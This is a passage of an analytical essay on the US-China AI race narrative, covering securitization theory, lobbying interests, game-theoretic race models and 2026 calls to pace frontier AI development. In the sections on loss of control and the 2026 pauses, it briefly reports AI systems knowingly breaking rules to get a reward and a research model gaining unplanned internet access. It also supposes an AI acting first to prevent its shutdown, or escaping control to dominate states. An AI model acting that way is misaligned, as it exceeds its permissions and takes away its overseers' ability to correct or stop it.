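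An advertisement from January 2025 contains all five elements. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer reports. Wang was the speaker, he wanted to protect the United States, and China was the threat. His audience was the president and the newspaper's readers, and a linked letter contained a five-point plan for winning. Two months later, Wang co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned against an all-out bid for dominance.

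An advertisement is only an attempt at securitization. The attempt succeeds if the audience accepts that the danger justifies breaking the usual rules, whether or not the danger is real. Governments have securitized imaginary threats and ignored real ones, so a critic who shows that officials securitized AI has not yet shown that they were wrong about China.

Many AI policies don't need securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug companies and aircraft makers routinely accept similar rules. A government would find it much harder to introduce a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above some level of capability unless people already saw AI as a threat.

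Securitization theory is closely related to constructivism, a school of international relations that emphasizes the meanings states attach to one another's power. Alexander Wendt, its best-known advocate, pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones. Constructivism explains better than realism why the NSCAI said China's progress would not be a security concern if not for its authoritarian government. The commissioners were reacting to who had the capability as much as to the capability itself.

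Constructivists add that calling something an arms race can help to make it one. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, calls the phrase a "performative act" for this reason. American officials announce a race, Chinese officials speed up because they conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, and the Americans then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may feel compelled to race if this story takes hold, even if it isn't racing now.

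The effect of words is hard to separate from the effect of actions. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* describes such a feedback loop and mentions a $47.5 billion fund that China announced in May 2024 to build up its chip industry. But by then the United States had been restricting China's access to chips for years. A government that can no longer buy the chips it wants has good reason to make its own, whether or not foreign politicians talk about a race.

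Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, offers better evidence that the words matter. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but it shows how the language could strengthen one side of a debate in another country.

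Defensive realists can accept much of this. Jervis had already argued that false beliefs about offensive warfare helped cause the arms race before 1914. Constructivists also claim that particular people promoted the belief in an AI race and could have described the same facts differently. To support this claim, they need to show who those people were and what effect they had.

### Who talks about a race, and how

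In *Mainframes* (2020), researchers at CSET made an early attempt to measure the language of AI competition. They searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019 for passages that described AI as a competition. They then sorted these passages by purpose: to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change in policy, or to criticize the idea of a competition.

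Most of the passages were explanations. Motivation and criticism were more common in Defense One, which mixes news with opinion, than in Reuters, a news agency. The people who most often used the idea to call for change were from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department in the United States, and from the French and Russian governments abroad.

The number of articles describing a competition kept growing, but their share of all AI articles in the three outlets peaked in 2015. This is some evidence against dating the race story from China's 2017 plan. But CSET also counted competition between companies, so the 2015 peak may partly reflect business news and doesn't show that talk about China peaked then.

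In a 2021 follow-up, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four ways of framing AI. Competition was the most common, appearing in 2020 about as often as the other three (killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work) combined. Specialist foreign policy outlets had become more varied in how they discussed AI, while general outlets had converged on competition. The race story dominated political commentary on AI, but that commentary was a small part of what people read about the technology. More than 95 per cent of the articles used none of the four frames, and many were financial reports.

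Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked at fewer texts in more detail. They chose 25 documents and statements by American government bodies, technical experts, CNN and The New York Times, tagged passages with 30 codes such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code appeared. They found that officials used two kinds of security language and a couple of texts used neither.

| | Threat language | Risk language | Ordinary politics |
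|---|---|---|---|
| **How the speaker describes AI** | A direct danger, usually involving an enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm | One policy subject among many |
| **What it justifies** | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs with other goals |
| **Example** | The NSCAI's interim report (2019) | Biden's executive order (2023) | A speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken (2024) |

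In the NSCAI's interim report, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of all the tags and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. Some of this difference arose because Congress had asked the commissioners about national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also considered whether Republicans prefer threat language and Democrats risk language, but found the evidence inconclusive, partly because one of Trump's orders, from 2020, mostly used risk language. They selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with security or technological risk, so their study can compare kinds of security language but can't show how much of the government's talk about AI concerned security.

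*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 publications that used the related phrase "AI cold war", along with a selection of policy documents. It traced the phrase to an October 2018 Wired article, which referred to an essay by Henry Kissinger on the dangers of AI. Writers who accepted the phrase cited military investment on both sides and the difficulty of separating civilian from military AI. Those who rejected it argued that it exaggerated China's abilities, served the interests of technology companies and defence contractors, and damaged scientific cooperation.

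He and Heeks also found that different groups promoted the race story in the two countries. In the United States, companies and national security officials pushed it. In China, according to the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, the central government securitized AI to mobilize local governments, businesses and the public. Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war as an American smear, so it could treat AI as a security matter while denying any such contest.

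Some of the language has a racial side. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) argues that talk of an AI arms race revives the older ideas that China and the West are civilizations bound to clash and that Asian technology threatens to overwhelm America. McInerney followed American coverage in 2022 and 2023 through daily news alerts and analysed selected passages. In one, an air force general said that American military AI would be more ethical than its rivals' because the United States was a "Judeo-Christian society". In another, a journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and described Chinese citizens as docile.

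McInerney compares this language with the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982, two men angry about layoffs in the car industry beat Vincent Chin to death in Detroit. Chin was Chinese American and did not work in the car industry. In McInerney's view, the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, also confused a people with a foreign government. MIT Technology Review found that 88 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

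McInerney picked the passages by hand, so they show that influential people used such language but not how common it was. The language continued. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". A speaker's racial prejudice is a reason to check their estimates of China more carefully, but it does not prove that China is harmless.

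Studies of texts are good at showing who spoke, to whom and in what terms, but they can't show that the words caused a policy. A commission might influence Congress with its talk of adversaries, or write that way because Congress already thought in those terms, and the word counts would look the same. Evidence about causes has to come from drafts, dated decisions and interviews with the people involved, such as The Wire China's interviews about the chip controls. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, also criticizes studies of metaphor in politics for using inconsistent definitions and methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

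### Who promoted the race, and what they asked for

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, tries to connect the promoters of the race story with their interests. It follows them from 2017 to 2025, a period in which both the promoters and their requests changed. One of the four summarized the findings in Transformer, which Hashim edits.

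| Period | Prominent promoters | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Facebook, defence contractors, the Pentagon | Less regulation, and a larger role for technology companies in the military |
| 2021 to 2024 | The NSCAI, Scale AI, Palantir, Anthropic, Aschenbrenner | More military spending on AI, and export controls on chips |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Nvidia, Trump's technology advisers | Fewer rules, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American technology |

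Technology executives began citing China early, both to resist regulation and to seek government money. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win the Chinese government's favour. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. The officials turned him down, and The New Yorker later reported that one official had concluded he was only making a sales pitch.

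The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Scale AI and Palantir called for more spending to counter China. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But Robert Work had wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI since 2015, before Scale AI existed, so the companies may have benefited from a change already under way.

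By 2025, advocates could use the race story to support almost any request. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Chatham House, a London think tank, identified the rise of "patriotic tech" as one of the industry's main trends in 2025 and early 2026.

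The chip industry shows how positions followed interests. Phenomenal World notes that when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should have leading American AI hardware. Within months, Nvidia was openly campaigning to sell there, while Anthropic cited the same race to argue for tighter controls. Since people used the idea of a race to support opposite policies, the idea alone cannot explain which policy the government chose. It made certain arguments respectable, and lobbying, beliefs about AGI and the president's own preferences then helped decide between them.

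In his own earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. His claim about the race story is more plausible for superintelligence than for AI in general, since the Russian and French governments also talked about competition in AI, and China's State Council called AI a focus of international competition in 2017.

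Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also supported CSET and RAND, which the article lists among the influences on Biden's policy. The foundation funds the journalism centre where the article's writer works, and once gave $30 million to OpenAI. The writer disclosed the connection and criticized several recipients of the foundation's money, which is reassuring. But the article's conclusion that race talk undermines cooperation on safety also fits the foundation's concern about catastrophic risks.

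### China as an argument against regulation

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but the main objection he stated in his veto message was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

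In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. The House passed the ban in May, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In May 2026, China again served as an argument against regulation when the Trump administration postponed an executive order on AI safety. The argument has had mixed success, and the Senate vote suggests that it is weaker when it conflicts with something else politicians value, such as the powers of their own states.

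Companies also changed their positions on regulation. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and within 15 months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. Leading the Future, a political action committee launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that help China gain superiority in AI.

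Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he supposes that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure.

Suppose a safety rule delays a country's developers by *d* months, and each month of delay reduces national security by *V*. The rule also reduces the probability of a disaster by *r*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. On security grounds, scrapping the rule makes sense only if *dV* is greater than *rH*. Abiri argues that *V* is small because rivals catch up quickly, and that *d* is small because good rules barely slow developers down. He also argues that deregulation increases dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, which makes *rH* larger.

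As evidence that rivals catch up, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. But a gap in test scores is a poor measure of a lead. Two models can get almost the same score on a test that is easy for both and still differ greatly on harder work. Advocates of primacy also believe that even a short lead will become valuable once AI speeds up its own development, and past test scores can't refute that.

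Abiri points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and helped to create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Clear rules can also reassure investors. These are good reasons to doubt that every AI regulation helps China. They apply less well to a rule that makes developers wait until they understand a dangerous system, because such a rule is meant to cause delay. For that kind of rule, the sizes of *r* and *H* matter most.

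### What critics would put in its place

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, collects several alternatives to the race frame. Its contributors disagree about how much of the frame to discard. Verity Harding, who leads the project, accepts that nations will compete over AI but thinks that calling it an arms race encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain. The historian Lawrence Freedman describes how domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real strategic needs can. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, reject the race altogether and want governments to judge AI policy by its practical benefits to the public.

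Another approach accepts that states compete but divides the race into parts. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that states are in two contests with different rules and stakes, rather than a single race. If he is right, a government that asks only who is ahead will often choose the wrong strategy.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would still treat AI as a security concern, but as a risk rather than a threat, and eventually as a matter for ordinary regulation. A government that treats AI-assisted biological weapons as a risk can tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders without first naming an enemy, and this will make other countries safer too. Their employer, an organization concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded the study, so one would expect them to propose treating AI as a shared risk.

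Other countries complain that the race story leaves them out. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach to China could upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety, and that the rivalry already affects supply chains around the world. According to He and Heeks, researchers have paid little attention to how developing countries see the supposed cold war. Southeast Asian governments gave one indication of their view when they decided whether to let Huawei build their 5G networks. They hedged to different degrees rather than choose a side, balancing economic benefits against security. In 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to cooperate on AI with both the United States and China. That same year, the African Union published a strategy that treats AI mainly as a tool for development.

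Richer middle powers often want to compete on their own terms. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI proposed "sovereign AI", in which the country would control everything from chips to models, and suggested offering it to countries wary of both superpowers. Some Korean companies objected that a national language model would divert money from useful applications and favour large technology firms like the one the adviser had come from. The European Union also talks about digital sovereignty while accepting much of the logic of a global race. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) recommends that Britain focus on bringing other countries together, which it does well, because it lacks the computing power and data to outpace China.

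These examples weaken the picture of a world with only two players more than they weaken realism. A state that hedges between two great powers, or builds its own technology because it trusts neither, is practising what realists call self-help. Kono Taro, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns in the Cambridge anthology that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about new technology, a view Waltz would have shared.

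### Replies to the critics

Someone with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. A company that makes missile defences has a reason to exaggerate the number of enemy missiles, but the missiles may still exist. Aschenbrenner's investment fund, which Transformer says now manages more than $1.5 billion, is a reason to check his forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The same applies to a foundation or university centre that depends on public concern about AI.

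Some people who used the frame had no product to sell. Axios reported in January 2025 that Biden's senior officials talked publicly about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said in private that the administration had calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. If officials had invented the race to persuade the public, they would probably have emphasized it more in public than in private. Officials do have budgets and careers to protect, and they are also trying to persuade somebody when they talk to reporters on background. Still, this is good evidence that many of them believed what they were saying. Transformer's article also accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

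The race frame also reflects some real competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real and barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh was once more cautious about calling the race a fiction. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), he and Cave warned that race rhetoric could encourage people to neglect safety, but added that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of its ambitions.

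Safety advocates have used security language too. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as "macrosecuritization", in which a speaker presents all of humanity as under threat. Yudkowsky's proposal that states be willing to bomb rogue data centres is at least as exceptional a measure as a Manhattan Project for AGI. Securitization theory applies equally well to both proposals, so a critic can't use it to dismiss the fear of China while exempting the fear of AI.

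Fear of losing control of AI and fear of China usually lead people to favor different policies. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that people with the first fear want countries to slow down and act together, while people with the second want their own country to speed up alone. The paper describes it as strange that many of the most influential figures in AI policy try to hold both views. Amodei would answer that democracies need a lead so that they can slow down without falling behind.

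Policies driven by fear of China can protect other countries by accident. If the American government made its AI laboratories guard their models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with the American decision to give up biological weapons, which the government made partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. That decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bound every state that joined.

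## The case that racing endangers every side

Some writers oppose racing to build superintelligence because the winner may not control what it builds, a danger that realist theory leaves out. These writers accept that great powers compete and that each must look after its own security. Many also grant, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the rest.

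By 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had warned that an AI race, or even talk of one, could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to expect a disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concluded that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. In October 2026, they and the international relations scholar Matthew Rendall published *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which divides the danger into the risks of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control.

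### Three risks

At most one state can win a race, and the state that starts it may lose. Even a winning state may find its lead worth less than it hoped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a system one step ahead would let its owner dominate rivals, although a system 15 steps ahead might. Getting that far ahead is hard when rivals can steal the leader's models. In 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand the most capable state attackers. Reaching the top levels would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

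A race could also start a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry about preventive attacks, as the critics of MAIM do, but they also describe slower routes to war. States under pressure might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI capability is hard to measure, two states could each believe they would win a war. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories. However, the three also note that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to launch a preventive attack but also less likely to guard against losing control.

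The third risk is losing control. Developers know little about why a trained system does what they reward, and it may behave differently once it is in use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward. In realist terms, a state with a decisive advantage would end anarchy by placing itself above all other states. If it lost control of its AI, the AI could take that position instead. A security dilemma could also arise between people and an AI system. People might try to shut the system down out of fear, and it might act first to prevent this, although both would have preferred to cooperate.

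Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they learn less about safety at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose most of their value if competitive pressure prevents a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

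Advocates of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems in order to learn how to control them, so slowing AI down also slows safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research. But it does not answer the point about time, and part of the work is political, such as reaching an agreement that keeps the loser of a race from starting a war. Advances in machine learning would not produce such an agreement by themselves.

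### When the reasons for racing count against it

Katzke and Futerman start from what advocates of racing assume and ask what else follows from it. They take no position on how hard superintelligence would be to control.

| What advocates of racing assume | What else follows |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would overpower any army and defeat nuclear deterrence. | Rivals have reason to attack before it is finished. If it escapes control, no army can stop it. |
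| The advantage would come in a sudden jump, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. | Developers would have very little time to make their methods of control work on a far more capable system. |
| States understand the stakes and put their survival first. | A state cannot count on its rivals to overlook the project. |
| Whoever controls the system could dominate other states. | The few people in control could also dominate their own country. |

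By this reasoning, a state could race without a serious risk of war in only three situations. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but that is unlikely to work because the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might expect to win, but that would require a close race that left no time for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead for alignment work, because a lead long enough for that work would also be long enough to frighten China. Espionage adds to the problem, because China could eliminate the lead by stealing the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

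The last row of the table concerns democracy, which Aschenbrenner wants an American victory to protect. But control of a superintelligent system would make a coup much easier for a company, an official or a project leader. A government in a race would also build the system quickly and in secret, leaving the public little chance to decide who should control it.

An advocate of primacy can avoid this argument by treating AI as a technology that spreads gradually through economies. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological advantage. But losing the race would then not threaten national survival, which leaves little reason to take extreme risks to win it.

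Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one ninth. They infer that inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough. The threshold is low because they value mutual restraint at 10 and racing alone at only 2. Somebody who expects the winner to keep control would not accept those numbers.

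They also give an example in which a state would still race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome they consider just as bad for them. Building it is then the smaller risk to the United States, although it endangers everybody. The example treats China's 20 per cent as fixed. If American restraint brought the figure below 10 per cent, holding back would be safer.

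Leaders might also disagree about whether a rival's victory would be as bad as human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Some Americans took the opposite view during the Cold War and said they would be "better dead than Red". A government that thinks like Compton will hold back at much lower levels of risk than one that thinks like those Americans.

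Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust two of its payoffs to try to show how the danger changes the game.

| Outcome for a state | Original payoff | Adjusted payoff | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | Winning may not bring a decisive advantage |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | A race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely |
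| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after these changes. But under the adjusted numbers, a state that races still does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Their argument therefore depends on a state being able to influence what its rival does. They say that racing persuades the rival that it must race too, whereas a state that holds back can use negotiation, and perhaps deterrence, to keep its rival from racing. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no state can be certain of that.

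### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early and more precise account of when competition makes developers careless. In its mathematical model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

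A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. Armstrong and colleagues state how much safety the leader can afford without showing the algebra, which is short:

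1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*.
2. If it goes just below that level, it wins and its project succeeds with a probability of about *s* − *D*. Winning is therefore worth about *s* − *D* to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. It will undercut the leader if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words if *s* is greater than *D*/*e*.

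The leader can therefore set safety no higher than *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. This matches the paper's result.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, the second team could catch up by giving up 0.2 of safety. At full enmity (*e* = 1), that lead allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, so a disaster has an 80 per cent chance. If *e* is 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5. A larger lead therefore increases safety, as advocates of primacy say, but hostility reduces it, as their critics say. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, so a policy that increases both can backfire. If export controls increased the leading country's lead by half but doubled the enmity between the rivals, the leader's safety level would fall by a quarter.

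Racing also leaves both teams worse off. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader would get a payoff of 1 and the second team 0.6 if both were completely safe. In the race, they get 0.5 and 0.3. But they cannot both remain completely safe without an agreement, because the second team could get almost 0.8 by cutting its precautions and winning while the leader kept to full safety. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the other.

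### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that extra information tends to make the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know every team's.

The case without any information is the easiest to work out. Let *n* be the number of teams and *μ* the highest capability a team can have. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, where *e* is enmity. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes its system less safe if it does. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1, so more teams or more enmity reduce safety.

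The table applies the paper's formulas to capabilities between 0 and 2, so the gap in capability between teams can be up to twice the most a team could gain by abandoning safety.

| Probability of disaster | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams know nobody's capability** | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| **Teams know only their own** | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
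| **Teams know everybody's** | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take risks, while a team that knows nothing about its position has less to gain from a small cut in safety. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams reduces the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

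These results complicate Sarah Kreps's case for more open development. In this model, learning that a rival is close usually makes the leader less careful. But inspections that reveal whether a rival is taking precautions could support an agreement to be careful, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest as a way out of the race.

They also recommend encouraging teams to merge. A government that combined its country's AI companies into one national project would reduce the number of teams but might increase the enmity between those that remained. The model also leaves out theft and war. A lead that a rival can steal, or that provokes an attack, provides less safety than *D*/*e* suggests.

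### When both sides would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two equal countries that can each develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets *A*, and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, *x*, of being first.

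Suppose being first is worth *A* to a country, being second is worth *B*, the slower country has a probability *x* of being first, and a country that accelerates alone counts the added danger as a loss of *c*. If both hold back, each expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. It gains by accelerating if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, mutual restraint is stable. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain before subtracting *c* is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so restraint is stable if both countries put *c* above 1.6.

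Even a very large harm, *c*, does not rule out a race in this model. Once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* whether or not the other accelerates, so the other loses nothing more by joining the race. The model assumes that a second racer adds no danger, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. If two racers are more dangerous than one, a country might do better to hold back even while its rival races.

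In both models, a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier, but only Armstrong and colleagues let a country choose how careful to be. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues instead have countries choose a speed repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If AGI is a long way off, those returns matter most, and a small reward for careful development can keep both countries patient. As AGI gets closer, the reward has to be larger. But careful development may bring no reward, since companies that release products sooner often win more customers.

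*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, extended a race model to dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. These dangers could also create conditions for cooperation. All such models leave the reader to supply the most important number, the harm a catastrophe would do, so they are more useful for finding out what two people disagree about than for deciding who is right.

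### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies described their own situation in similar terms when they signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anybody could understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

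The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a call to slow AI down. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) was closer to the text, in which the signatories ask for the ability to slow down if necessary. That request suits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which monitoring alone would not be enough. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

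Amodei had proposed the entente strategy in 2024, but in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

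This plan is closer to his earlier strategy than it might seem, because waiting uses up a lead. A six-month lead would cover two 90-day waits if the rival kept working at full speed. The law would bind every American company at once, but not Chinese ones.

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after the company found that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. A company can evidently stop some of its work for days without its competitors' agreement. It is much less certain that one would stop for months, because neither pause was long enough for OpenAI to lose much of its position.

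The White House was unsympathetic. In September, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and everybody else and would stay ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was treating victory and control as the same thing, which opponents of racing dispute. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to meet. The industry was also divided. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

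### If only one side pauses

Opponents of a pause usually argue that it would hand the lead to a less careful rival. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answered that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

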